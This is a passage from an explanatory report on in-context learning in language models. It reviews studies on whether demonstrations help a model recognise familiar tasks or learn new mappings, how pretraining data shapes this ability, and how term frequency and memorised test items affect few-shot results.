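Ada scores close to guessing throughout. Extra examples make no difference to Davinci's score when the labels are random, but raise it by nine points when the labels are arbitrary numbers. With 32 examples, Davinci does almost as well with numbers as with correct labels. The GPT-3 scores come from only 150 test items per dataset, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the averages over all 16 datasets show the same trends. On those averages, even Ada beat guessing by around 10 points with eight randomly labelled examples, so recognition doesn't need a large model or many examples.

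The gains from arbitrary labels also depended on the task, rising more steeply for judging sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues think models rely more on pretraining when the mapping is harder to work out.

Arbitrary labels sometimes did better than correct ones. With 32 examples, Davinci judged whether tweets expressed a given stance on atheism with 51% accuracy when the labels were numbers, 37% with correct labels and 29% with random ones. Perhaps the ordinary label words brought in unhelpful associations. But the prompts with numbers also used plainer wording, so the difference may not come from the labels.

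These results limit the main finding of Min and colleagues to smaller models and shorter prompts more than they contradict it. Most of their experiments used models with up to 13 billion weights and prompts with up to 16 demonstrations. Pan and colleagues also found only a small gap between correct and random labels under those conditions. The gap widened in larger models because correct labels became more useful while random ones did not.

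### GPT-4 switches from the familiar sum to the new one

A single model can shift from retrieval to learning as its prompt gets longer. Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 solved sums with an unfamiliar operator that follows the rule a (?) b = a + b + 1, so 3 (?) 5 = 9. Asked for 4 (?) 6, a model that retrieves ordinary addition answers 10, while one that follows the examples answers 11.

The percentages below come from subtracting the published error rates from 100:

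| Examples in the prompt | Answers equal to a + b | Answers equal to a + b + 1 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 | 29.8 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 | 1.9 |

The first example is incorrect as ordinary addition, but it makes GPT-4 much more likely to add. It shows that the task is arithmetic with a result near the sum, and addition is by far the most familiar task of that kind. The second example has a similar effect. By the fourth, GPT-4 gives the answer that fits the examples about 40% of the time, and by the eighth it gives that answer clearly more often than the ordinary sum.

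If the model is weighing a list of known tasks, addition starts with a large advantage that each example reduces. The model has to allow for some errors, though, because if it assumed that addition always gives the exact sum, a single example with an answer one too high would rule out addition. Lin and Lee allow for errors in their idealised predictor by assuming that the labels in pretraining are noisy.

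GPT-4 ignores the wrong answers in its prompt when given two examples but copies them when given eight or more, so an experiment's conclusion can depend on how many examples it uses. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 acquired a mapping it lacked, because it could surely add two numbers and then one more if told to. If retrieval includes selecting among compositions of known tasks, the whole table can be described as retrieval, first of a common task and then of a rarer one. Whether or not we call it retrieval, the answers with eight or more examples depend on how the examples pair questions with results, which goes beyond task recognition as Pan and colleagues define it.

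Even when the examples are correct, the model may first retrieve a familiar task that is the wrong one. In another test by Lin and Lee, the prompt paired the English question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, then asked about a banana. GPT-3.5 answered in Korean that bananas are yellow, when it should have translated the question.

Lin and Lee also predict that wrong labels do more harm in longer prompts. Min and colleagues had seen no such effect with random labels, but their prompts contained at most 32 examples. Lin and Lee tested longer prompts on newer models that accept them, such as Mistral 7B. Error rates eventually rose with random labels, and the rise began at much shorter prompt lengths than with correct labels. Random labels therefore seemed harmless in the earlier tests partly because the prompts contained so few of them.

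### Can a prompt fully override what a model already prefers?

Some of the old behaviour survived in both the reversal test and the arithmetic test. The prompts may have been too short, or pretraining may leave preferences that no prompt can remove. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) takes a position between pure retrieval and ordinary learning, as its title indicates. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) quotes a conclusion, apparently from that paper, that label relationships inferred from pretraining have "a lasting effect that cannot be surmounted by in-context observations".

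The GPT-4 figures give this some support. After four examples, ordinary sums slightly outnumbered the new answers. After eight, the new answers led by 3.7 to 1. If the odds had kept growing by the same factor every four examples, the lead would have been about 80 to 1 after 16, but it was 5.6 to 1. These are proportions over many prompts, so the slowdown could come from a few questions that GPT-4 kept answering with ordinary sums. Either way, it still gave some ordinary sums after 16 examples. The evidence doesn't justify "cannot", because these tests gave GPT-4 and text-davinci-002 at most 32 examples.

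The strong claim looks safer for small models. The subtitle of *Semantic Anchors*, published in November 2025, states that small language models "cannot flip their labels", which matches what Lu and colleagues reported two and a half years earlier. The paper also cites work in which it was hard to override the usual meanings of labels in smaller models, even with hundreds of examples. In its account, label words act as anchors, and a prompt cannot freely reassign their meanings. It cites earlier findings that changing "positive" to "great" can move accuracy by tens of points.

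Earlier examples in a prompt can also slow a network's adjustment to later ones. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on linear and quadratic functions, then tested them on prompts that began with up to 20 examples of one kind and switched to the other without marking the change. The more linear examples came first, the worse the networks predicted the quadratic function. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the last. Networks trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest on quadratic functions, and those trained on a random mixture were the least robust. The paper cautions against treating these figures as estimates for large language models, but the results show that adjustment can be slow even when a network has learned both tasks and the examples of the second are correct.

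None of these label tests used a large model from 2025 or 2026. The finding that small models recognise tasks without learning new mappings has held up best. Random labels still appear nearly harmless on average for the models and prompt lengths of 2022, but this is not true of in-context learning in general. It is harder to predict how completely today's largest models would follow reversed labels, because greater size seems to help them do so but instruction tuning may hinder it.

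### Do recognition and learning compete during pretraining?

If recognition and learning are separate abilities, a model might improve at one while getting worse at the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. For each model, they tested 16 copies saved during pretraining and the final version on the same 16 datasets that Pan and colleagues used. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels, and learning by accuracy with arbitrary symbols.

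They counted two successive copies as showing competition if one accuracy rose and the other fell, each by more than one point. The intensity is the loss divided by the gain. For example, if recognition falls by four points while learning rises by two, the intensity is 2.

Every model showed some competition, and a few showed it in somewhat more than half of the intervals. Those higher rates suggest a real trade-off but do not establish one, because two scores that fluctuated independently, with rises and falls equally likely, would move in opposite directions about half the time. The one-point threshold excludes the smallest fluctuations but does not solve this problem.

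Wang and colleagues also found that models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at ordinary in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.591. This correlation was based on at most 11 models, two of which clearly did not fit the pattern. Within a single training run, competition could also coincide with improvement. In-context learning improved in 78% of the intervals with competition for MiniCPM-2B and in 57% for Amber-7B.

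The comparison by size is more controlled because the six Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion weights, differ in little else. Competition appeared earlier in the larger models but was less intense on average, with one exception. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has enough capacity to keep the two abilities separate. If so, this would help explain why large models can follow new labels without losing their ability to do familiar tasks.

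They used the supposed trade-off by combining two copies of the model from different points in training, one chosen for recognition and the other for learning. The combination outperformed a single model more than twice their combined size. Combining two models' predictions often improves accuracy anyway, so the gain alone doesn't show that competition between recognition and learning had held either one back.

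The training data seemed to matter as well. MiniCPM-2B's in-context learning had stopped improving by the later part of its first training stage, which used rougher unlabelled text. It began to improve again when its developers mixed in high-quality labelled data. CrystalCoder-7B improved more than Amber-7B in its second stage, when its developers added code, and it showed much less competition. But these models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show which texts made the difference.

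## Which pretraining texts support in-context learning?

Pretraining text rarely looks like a few-shot prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (Han, Simig and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the training text of OPT, a language model from Meta, in which a sports fan argues about whether an American football team would have won if its running back had stayed fit. The passage has no labels or fixed format, yet models trained on such text can classify news stories from a few labelled examples.

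Theories of in-context learning differ on which pretraining texts should help most. Xie and colleagues and Min and colleagues suggest that demonstrations help the model locate a topic or task it already knows. If so, the most helpful texts should resemble the task, such as texts about films for a test on film reviews. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that models instead use a general mechanism that finds a similar passage earlier in the prompt and copies what followed it. In that case, the helpful texts could be about anything. Han and colleagues set out these two predictions and searched OPT's training text to see which was right.

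### Searching OPT's training text

Their method, ORCA-ICL, adapts one that Han and Yulia Tsvetkov designed in 2022 for zero-shot prompts. It relies on gradients. A model's gradient on a text is a list with one number for each weight, which measures how fast the prediction error on that text changes as the weight changes. Training on the text moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should also reduce the error on the other.

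The search for a single task goes as follows:

1. Build few-shot prompts for 500 examples of the task, and compute the gradient of the model's error on the correct answers.
2. Compute the gradient for every pretraining text, and measure its cosine similarity to the gradient from step 1.
3. Take the 400 texts with the highest similarity.
4. Train the original model briefly on those texts.
5. Recompute the few-shot gradient on the resulting model, choose 400 more texts, and train the original model on everything chosen so far. Continue for up to five rounds.

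Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their sizes:

cos(g, h) = (g · h) ÷ (|g| |h|)

Suppose a model had only two weights and its few-shot gradient were (3, 4). A text with gradient (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A text with gradient (40, 30) would get the same score. A text with gradient (−4, 3) would score 0, because a small step along it leaves the few-shot error unchanged. The later rounds reduce noise and may also keep the search from choosing only texts that push the model towards one of the labels.

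Han and colleagues started with 48 classification tasks, kept the 17 on which demonstrations improved performance by at least 10%, and picked six of those. Their prompts had four demonstrations per label and no instruction. They used the version of OPT with 6.7 billion weights and searched 2.5 million texts of 2,048 tokens each, about 3% of the corpus. The search took about a week per task on 32 graphics processors.

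The extra training was very little, at most 2,000 texts and 125 weight updates, so it seems more likely to have strengthened something the model could nearly do than to have taught it a new subject. As a control, they trained the model on equal amounts of random pretraining text, using five samples. They also tested the model without demonstrations (zero-shot), because if the texts helped just as much there, their benefit would not be specific to in-context learning.

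These are the accuracies, in per cent, when the same task guided the search and served as the test:

| Task | Few-shot, selected texts | Few-shot, random texts | Zero-shot, original model | Zero-shot, selected texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS Spam (spotting spam) | 64.69 | 46.55 | 44.41 | 43.84 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 83.15 | 75.87 | 46.82 | 46.83 |
| Story Cloze (coherence of stories) | 67.47 | 65.25 | 50.43 | 51.39 |
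| AG News (news topics) | 75.40 | 73.77 | 46.14 | 44.05 |
| Sentiment140 (mood of tweets) | 66.66 | 66.00 | 55.84 | 54.90 |
| TweetQA (checking answers) | 61.31 | 61.33 | 50.44 | 50.32 |

The selected texts beat random ones on four of the six tasks, but two of those gains are only about two points. Han and colleagues count a gain if it exceeds one standard deviation of the random runs, which would happen by chance about one time in six. They also report the best of the five rounds for each result, which favours the selected texts further.

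The largest gain, 20 points on SMS Spam, is hard to interpret. Before any extra training, OPT scored 45.07% on this task with demonstrations, which is below chance and less than a point above its zero-shot score. That result is difficult to reconcile with the rule for choosing tasks. Part of the gain may come from correcting a bias towards one of the two labels. The seven-point gain on film reviews is easier to interpret because the model was already doing that task well.

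Texts chosen for one task often helped with others. For example, texts chosen for news topics raised the score on SMS Spam to 59.24%. But texts chosen for SMS Spam did worse than random texts on film reviews, news topics and tweets, so some of the benefit must be task-specific.

No zero-shot score rose by more than a point, which suggests that the selected texts help the model use demonstrations. But zero-shot scores are an imperfect control, because the model has little indication of what to do without an instruction or demonstrations, and most of its scores are close to guessing. If the selected texts also improved its knowledge of sentiment, the improvement might not show until demonstrations identified the task.

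### What the selected texts have in common

To compare topics, Han and colleagues used MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other. A separate network turns each text into a list of numbers, and MAUVE compares the distributions of the two sets of lists. On five of the six tasks, the selected texts were no closer to the task than random texts were, and on film reviews they were less close.

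This counts against the simplest version of task retrieval, in which a model gets better at classifying film reviews by training on more text about films. Han and colleagues suggest that the texts improved a "meta ability" to learn from context, whatever the subject. That is closer to what this report calls procedure retrieval.

A defender of task retrieval could reply that selecting a task is also a general skill, and that texts on any subject let a model practice the inference Xie and colleagues describe. If OPT had already learned to recognize praise for a film, more film reviews would help little, while more practice at inferring the task from context might help a lot. The topic result is therefore evidence against the idea that supportive texts work by supplying the task, but it doesn't show that the prompt fails to select one.

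This reply is more plausible because the search, as Han and colleagues point out, finds texts that would improve the finished model. It may miss texts that were essential early in training, because the model has already learned from them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

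The second finding is that the selected texts had a lower Zipf coefficient than random ones for all six tasks, meaning that less common tokens take up more of the text. The coefficient is the s in 1 ÷ rank^s, which roughly describes how a token's frequency falls with its rank in most text. The tenth most common token occurs a tenth as often as the most common one when s = 1, and about a sixth as often when s = 0.8.

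The third finding is that distant context helped less than usual in the selected texts. Han and colleagues measured this with a smaller OPT model:

information gain = error with a short context − error with a long context

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. If that probability is 0.2 with the short context and 0.3 with the long one, the error drops by ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or 0.41, which is the information gain. The short context averaged 128 tokens and the long one 256, 512 or 1,024. The selected texts had lower information gain than random ones, and the gap grew as the long context got longer.

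This is surprising, since one would expect a model to learn to use context from texts where context is useful. Han and colleagues suggest that the selected texts contain distracting passages, so the model has to work out which earlier parts are relevant. A model given a few-shot prompt has to do something similar, because only some of the demonstrations have the same label as the test input. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they note that a text's distant context can also be unhelpful simply because it is irrelevant.

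The search may also have missed useful passages inside long texts. To save computation, it gave each group of four texts a single score, so a short helpful passage had to stand out among about 8,000 tokens. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that distracting material and redundancy make it harder to trace a model's output to its training texts. It gets better results by scoring individual tokens and combining the highest scores. The paper tested this only on tracing invented facts, but the same problem could affect this search too.

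### Models trained on one kind of text

Training new models on different corpora avoids the influence of text that an existing model has already learned from. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* with HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3. They trained versions with 1.3 billion weights on text from single sources, such as blogs or news, and on several mixtures. In one test, the model has to identify the topic of a news headline, so training on news should help. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100, and always giving the most common answer would score 8.3.

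| Training text | Zero-shot | 70 examples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 48.0 | 14.4 |
| Blogs | 49.3 | 60.7 |
| Questions and answers, encyclopedias | 37.7 | 42.8 |
| Questions and answers, encyclopedias, news | 51.9 | 27.5 |
| Full corpus | 42.8 | 59.6 |

The news model beats the full-corpus model zero-shot, so it must have learned something about news topics. But its score collapses when the prompt includes 70 correctly labelled headlines. Adding news to the mixture of questions, answers and encyclopedias likewise raises the zero-shot score by 14 points and lowers the few-shot score by 15. A model can evidently learn a task in pretraining without being able to use demonstrations of it. One possible reason is that news articles seldom list 70 short items in the same format, so the prompt is unlike most of the text that a model trained only on news has seen.

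Mixing sources sometimes produced an ability that neither source produced alone. When judging film reviews with 70 examples, a model trained on community forums scored 57.8% and one trained on questions and answers scored 54.7%, but a model trained on both scored 76.4%. Shin and colleagues suggest that varied text forces a model to learn a wider range of prediction tasks, which helps it with new ones. But variety alone is not enough, since a model trained on forums and news scored only 54.2%.

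Relevant text helped when it contained examples of the task. About 2.5% of the question-and-answer corpus is questions about English, often with Korean sentences next to their translations. The model trained on that corpus was poor at most few-shot tasks, but it translated from Korean to English better than any other model trained on a single source, and slightly better than the model trained on the full corpus. This result fits task retrieval well, because the paired sentences could teach both the mapping from Korean to English and the format.

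Blogs, forums and news differ in topic, length, style and repetitiveness, so these comparisons can't identify which property matters. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied such properties one at a time. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight characters with number labels, followed by a ninth whose label the network had to predict. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could predict its label using either what it had learned in training or the earlier examples in the sequence.

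The test used two characters that the network had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random. The weights could not contain this pairing, so a network could beat guessing only by using the labels shown earlier in the sequence. Networks did better at this when they were trained on more bursty sequences, or on more characters with each one appearing less often, but they also got worse at recalling labels from training. It seems that when items are too rare to memorise but tend to recur close together, a network gains more from using the context than from storing labels. Networks could do both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with a Zipf coefficient of about 1, close to that of natural language.

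A very skewed distribution weakened in-context learning in these experiments too, which agrees with the flatter distribution in the texts chosen from OPT's corpus. The agreement is loose, because one coefficient describes characters across a whole training set and the other describes tokens within a single text. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, derive a trade-off in which heavy-tailed training distributions make task selection more robust but weaken generalisation.

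### Parallel phrases

Ordinary text often repeats a pattern with different contents. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that language models learn to use demonstrations by training on such repetition. They call two phrases that follow the same pattern in the same stretch of text a parallel structure. In their example, a passage on public health contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later, "Infant mortality in 2013". The first phrase indicates what kind of word should end the second, much as a demonstration does.

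To find these pairs, they trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it then predicted the end of the later phrase better:

strength = log P(last token, after the step) − log P(last token, before the step)

If the step raised the probability of "2013" from 0.10 to 0.12, the strength would be ln(1.2), or about 0.18. Two unrelated phrases would have a strength of about zero. Checking every pair separately would take too long, so the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at once. On a sample of texts, the resulting strengths had a correlation of 0.71 with the exact ones.

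They then damaged the strongest parallels by replacing the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They continued training GPT-2 models on the damaged text, and trained others on text with the same number of random replacements in random places. The tests were nine simple tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense, copying words and recognising palindromes, with 64 to 128 demonstrations. The scores below are percentage points above guessing:

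| Training text | 345 million weights | 744 million weights | 1.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 34.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Random tokens replaced | 34.9 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Parallel structures damaged | 16.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 |

Across these models and a smaller one, damaging the parallels reduced the in-context score by an average of 51.1%, compared with 1.5% for random damage. The loss was smaller in larger models, at 52% for the first model in the table and 37% and 38% for the other two. The two larger models did better after random damage than after undamaged text, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little here, but the effect of damaging the parallels is much larger.

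In-context learning doesn't come only from exact repetition. When Chen and colleagues damaged parallel phrases but left intact the pairs that ended in the same two tokens, in-context learning performance still fell by an average of 37.9%. Scores on the copying task fell by 81.8%, even though the text still contained plenty of exact repetition. Damaging tokens that depended on distant context in other ways reduced performance by only 17.5%.

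This seems to conflict with the finding that distant context was less useful than usual in the texts that helped OPT, but the two results may describe different stages of learning. A model could first learn to use context from easy parallels and, once it handles those well, gain more from texts in which the relevant context is hard to pick out. Neither experiment tested this by following a model through pretraining.

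Chen and colleagues also asked whether the damage made the models worse at the tasks themselves. They trained each damaged model on 128 examples of every task, this time changing its weights. The models trained on broken parallels then did about as well as those trained on random damage (62.4% versus 62.1% at the largest size). This fits task retrieval, since the models could apparently still do the tasks but no longer identified them from demonstrations. But they may also have lost an ability to learn from demonstrations. Since 128 examples might be enough to teach such simple tasks again, the similar scores don't prove that the original knowledge survived.

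The experiment's main weakness is that the damaged text, besides lacking parallels, contained patterns that broke off at the last word, so it may have taught the models that an established pattern is a poor guide to what comes next. Chen and colleagues chose this method to undo what GPT-2 had already learned, because they could not afford to train models from scratch. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of how a model can lose in-context learning than of how it acquires it.

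### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models from scratch, without altering the text, to test whether a model needs practice at copying to learn from demonstrations. Transformers usually develop induction heads early in training. These parts of the network carry out the copying that Olsson and colleagues described. For example, after reading "public static void", the network can predict "void" the next time it reads "public static".

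The HAPAX training method ignores the model's error on any token that completes a repeated pair. The model still reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them. They made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. By the end of training, a HAPAX model with one billion weights was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than an ordinary model of the same size. A separate test that ignored the same number of tokens at random showed that the reduced training signal was not the cause.

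In the test tasks, the model had to produce the answer itself, such as the capital of Egypt after examples for Greece and China. On 34 tasks with five demonstrations each, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues left out every demonstration with the same answer as the test question, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ordinary model had evidently copied some of its correct answers from the prompt.

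Answering "Cairo" and completing "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" are the simplest kind of task retrieval, and models developed this ability at about the same time with or without practice at copying. Copying mattered much more for the three tasks that used whole sentences. On those, the HAPAX model scored 9.4% and the ordinary model 39.2%, but the ordinary model's score fell to 4.7% when the correct answer no longer appeared among the demonstrations. Review classification also uses a few labels that recur in the prompt, so copying may help a good deal there too. The scores are low overall, and the main comparison comes from one training run of each kind, although a pair of larger models gave similar results.

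Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the texts that produce induction heads. They used influence functions to estimate each training text's effect on the heads. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how it would differ if one text had been given slightly more or less weight in training. The most influential texts were highly repetitive and included code, markup, database entries and strings of nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg".

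They checked the estimates by retraining small models, with 14 to 160 million weights. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads, while repeating those texts made them appear sooner. Leaving out or repeating random texts had little effect. But the models that lacked the influential texts eventually caught up, and the heads still strengthened when the training ignored 95% of the texts in a short period. Repetitive texts therefore help the heads form sooner, but no small set of documents seems to be essential.

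The same changes affected the models' in-context learning score, which Chen, Luo and Pan take as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But this score measures how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the first 50. Şahin and colleagues show that a very similar measure mostly reflects copying. Their HAPAX models got worse on it during training but kept their few-shot accuracy. Chen, Luo and Pan's result therefore links repetitive text more firmly to copying than to few-shot learning.

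### Documents behind facts and documents behind reasoning

Influence functions can also show whether a model's answer depends on documents that contain the answer, as instance retrieval would predict. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied them to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For each model, they ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved doing short calculations, finding the slope between two points, or solving a simple equation.

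The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which had to answer more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though the sample contained answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents outside the top 500 that contained steps of the solution.

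The most influential documents for mathematical questions often explained or applied a method. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included some that showed how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. These results are consistent with retrieving a procedure to answer mathematical questions and recalling particular information to answer factual ones.

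Unlike the texts that improved OPT, these documents were closely related to the task. The prompts may explain the difference. Ruis and colleagues gave no demonstrations and asked the model to think step by step, so the method had to come from its weights. The OPT prompts had eight or more demonstrations and required only a short label as the answer, so the model could score higher by using the prompt better, without knowing anything more about the subject.

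The five million documents were a small sample of the training data, so rare documents outside it may have had more influence. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple calculations, especially because the documents they found were so relevant. They also left out the instruction-tuning data. The most important limit for in-context learning is that their influence estimates treated the attention layers as fixed. Those layers carry information between parts of a prompt, including from a demonstration to the test question, so a similar study of few-shot prompts would also have to trace how those layers were trained.

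## Do models do better on what was common or memorised in training?

Researchers can test for retrieval by counting how often a number or a task occurs in the pretraining text, then checking whether the model does better on the common ones. This takes much less computation than tracing an answer back to particular documents. A model that retrieves its answers should do best on what it has seen most, while one that applies a general rule should do about equally well on anything the rule covers.

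### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, made this comparison for arithmetic. They used three models from EleutherAI, whose training text is public, and counted how often each whole number below a million occurs in it. Then they asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with up to 16 solved examples in the prompt. The first number was always below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. They ranked the first numbers by frequency and calculated:

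performance gap = accuracy on the most common tenth − accuracy on the rarest tenth

These are the results for GPT-J, the largest of the three models. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points. In the last two columns, the questions use "#" instead of "plus", so the model has to work out the operation from the examples.

| Examples | Multiplication | Gap | Addition | Gap | Addition written as # | Gap |
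|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | – | – |
| 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 70.8 | 91.4 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 24.8 |
| 8 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 89.6 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 38.5 |

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J is about 78 percentage points more accurate at multiplying the most common numbers than the rarest. Its accuracy on problems with 24 is over 20 points higher than on problems with 23. Even the rare numbers occur millions of times in the training text.

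Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the exact sums in their test and found almost none. Razeghi and colleagues reply that such a search misses simpler patterns, since the frequency of a single number predicts accuracy. The accuracy gap between common and rare cases widens when they count how often the first number appears near the correct answer. With two examples in the prompt, the gap rises from 77.6 to 89.9 points for multiplication and from 16.8 to 21.9 for addition. A model that had stored particular products and sums would show this pattern.

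A model that calculates could also do better on common numbers. The most common numbers in ordinary text tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easy by any method. A model may also represent common numbers more precisely, which would make any procedure work better on them. Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim and recommend experiments that intervene during training. Task retrieval alone doesn't predict the gap either. If the prompt only identifies the task as multiplication, that doesn't explain why the model multiplies 24 better than 23.

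The table also contains evidence both for and against task retrieval. Two examples raise accuracy on addition from 2% to 88%. Two sums can't teach a model to add, so they must have brought out an ability it already had. But when "#" replaces "plus", GPT-J gets only 26% right after 16 examples, although it gets nearly 90% of the same sums right when the question names the operation. An ideal Bayesian selector with addition among its candidate tasks would have identified it after an example or two, so GPT-J is evidently poor at selecting even a task it can do.

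With eight examples, GPT-J showed no gap between common and rare cases on one very simple task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. It got 99.6% of these conversions right. It may have found a rule that works for any number, although accuracy this high leaves almost no room for a gap.

Writing the same sum in different numerals changes its familiarity but not its mathematical difficulty. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that models calculate better when the numerals come in scripts and formats that are common in their training data. Familiarity must therefore matter somehow, if only because models read familiar numerals more reliably.

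### Memorised datasets and leaked test items

A model may have memorised whole test items, because many of the datasets researchers use are on the web. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) tested whether demonstrations help GPT-4 to recall items from such datasets. They cut each item in two, gave GPT-4 the first piece and the item's label, and asked it for the second. The demonstrations were up to 200 other items from the same dataset, with both pieces and their labels. They counted an item as memorised if GPT-4's completion matched the original exactly or nearly. GPT-4 judged the matches, and people checked its judgements. In separate prompts, GPT-4 did the ordinary task of predicting the labels of the same items.

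Without demonstrations, GPT-4 reproduced between 11% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 demonstrations it reproduced between 18% and 63.5%, and with 100 or 200 between 24% and 75%. Leaving the labels out of the prompts made little difference on three of the four datasets, so most of the increase came from the demonstrations' inputs.

Golchin and colleagues then correlated the share of reproduced items with GPT-4's accuracy on the ordinary task. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together.

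| Dataset | Items reproduced with 200 demonstrations | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 75% | 1.00 |
| TREC (types of question) | about 40% | 0.91 |
| DBpedia (topics of encyclopedia entries) | about 53% | 0.88 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 24% | −0.30 |

Demonstrations raised accuracy above the zero-shot level on the first three datasets, where the correlation is very strong, but not on RTE, where it is negative. Golchin and colleagues therefore ask how much of the success of in-context learning comes from memory.

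These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The study used five prompt lengths, so each correlation seems to rest on only five points. Adding demonstrations could also raise both quantities for separate reasons. GPT-4 nearly always labelled the memorised items more accurately than the others, which is stronger evidence. But an item with a predictable ending may also be easier to classify, so this doesn't prove that memorisation improved the labelling.

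Some of the matches may not come from memory. In one WNLI item, the first piece is "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and the second replaces "he" with a name. Once a few demonstrations have shown this pattern, there are only two likely completions, and the label indicates which is right. WNLI is also the dataset where removing the labels mattered, lowering the share of matches by 22.5 points with 200 demonstrations. Golchin and colleagues attribute this drop to the dataset often containing both completions, with different labels. But we would also expect the drop if GPT-4 had been working out the endings from the pattern.

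Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is a rival explanation for few-shot gains. A model that could always recall the answers would score well without demonstrations, so contamination can explain the gains only if the demonstrations help the model recall the answers, perhaps by showing which dataset the question comes from. Random labels in the prompt would not prevent this kind of recall, so the small effect of random labels that Min and colleagues found on public datasets is consistent with recall of answers as well as recall of tasks.

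Contamination can't easily explain the gains that Pan and colleagues found with arbitrary labels. Even if a model remembered that a review was "positive", it would still have to learn from the prompt that "positive" was now "0". Golchin and colleagues don't show that GPT-4 recalled any answers, because their completion test asked only for text and either gave the model the label or left it out. They also deliberately chose datasets that GPT-4 had probably trained on, so their figures don't indicate how common contamination is.

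New test items would rule out this kind of recall. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) uses Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and can be applied to any new string. However, a model can fail on a new item of a familiar kind for reasons other than not having memorised it. It can also succeed without any skill beyond that kind of task, so experimenters have to change the task itself to find out how far the skill extends.

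### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the conditions of 11 tasks that models usually do well. For example, they asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry happens at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 + 34 is 62 rather than 61, but the procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same. The prompts had no demonstrations. The researchers also asked a simpler question, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the model had understood the change.

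These are GPT-4's accuracies, in per cent, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual version | Changed version | Check question, changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, in base 10 or base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Output of Python programs, counting list positions from 0 or from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Deduction from premises that fit or contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
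| Completing a set in the card game SET, with the usual or an altered rule | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
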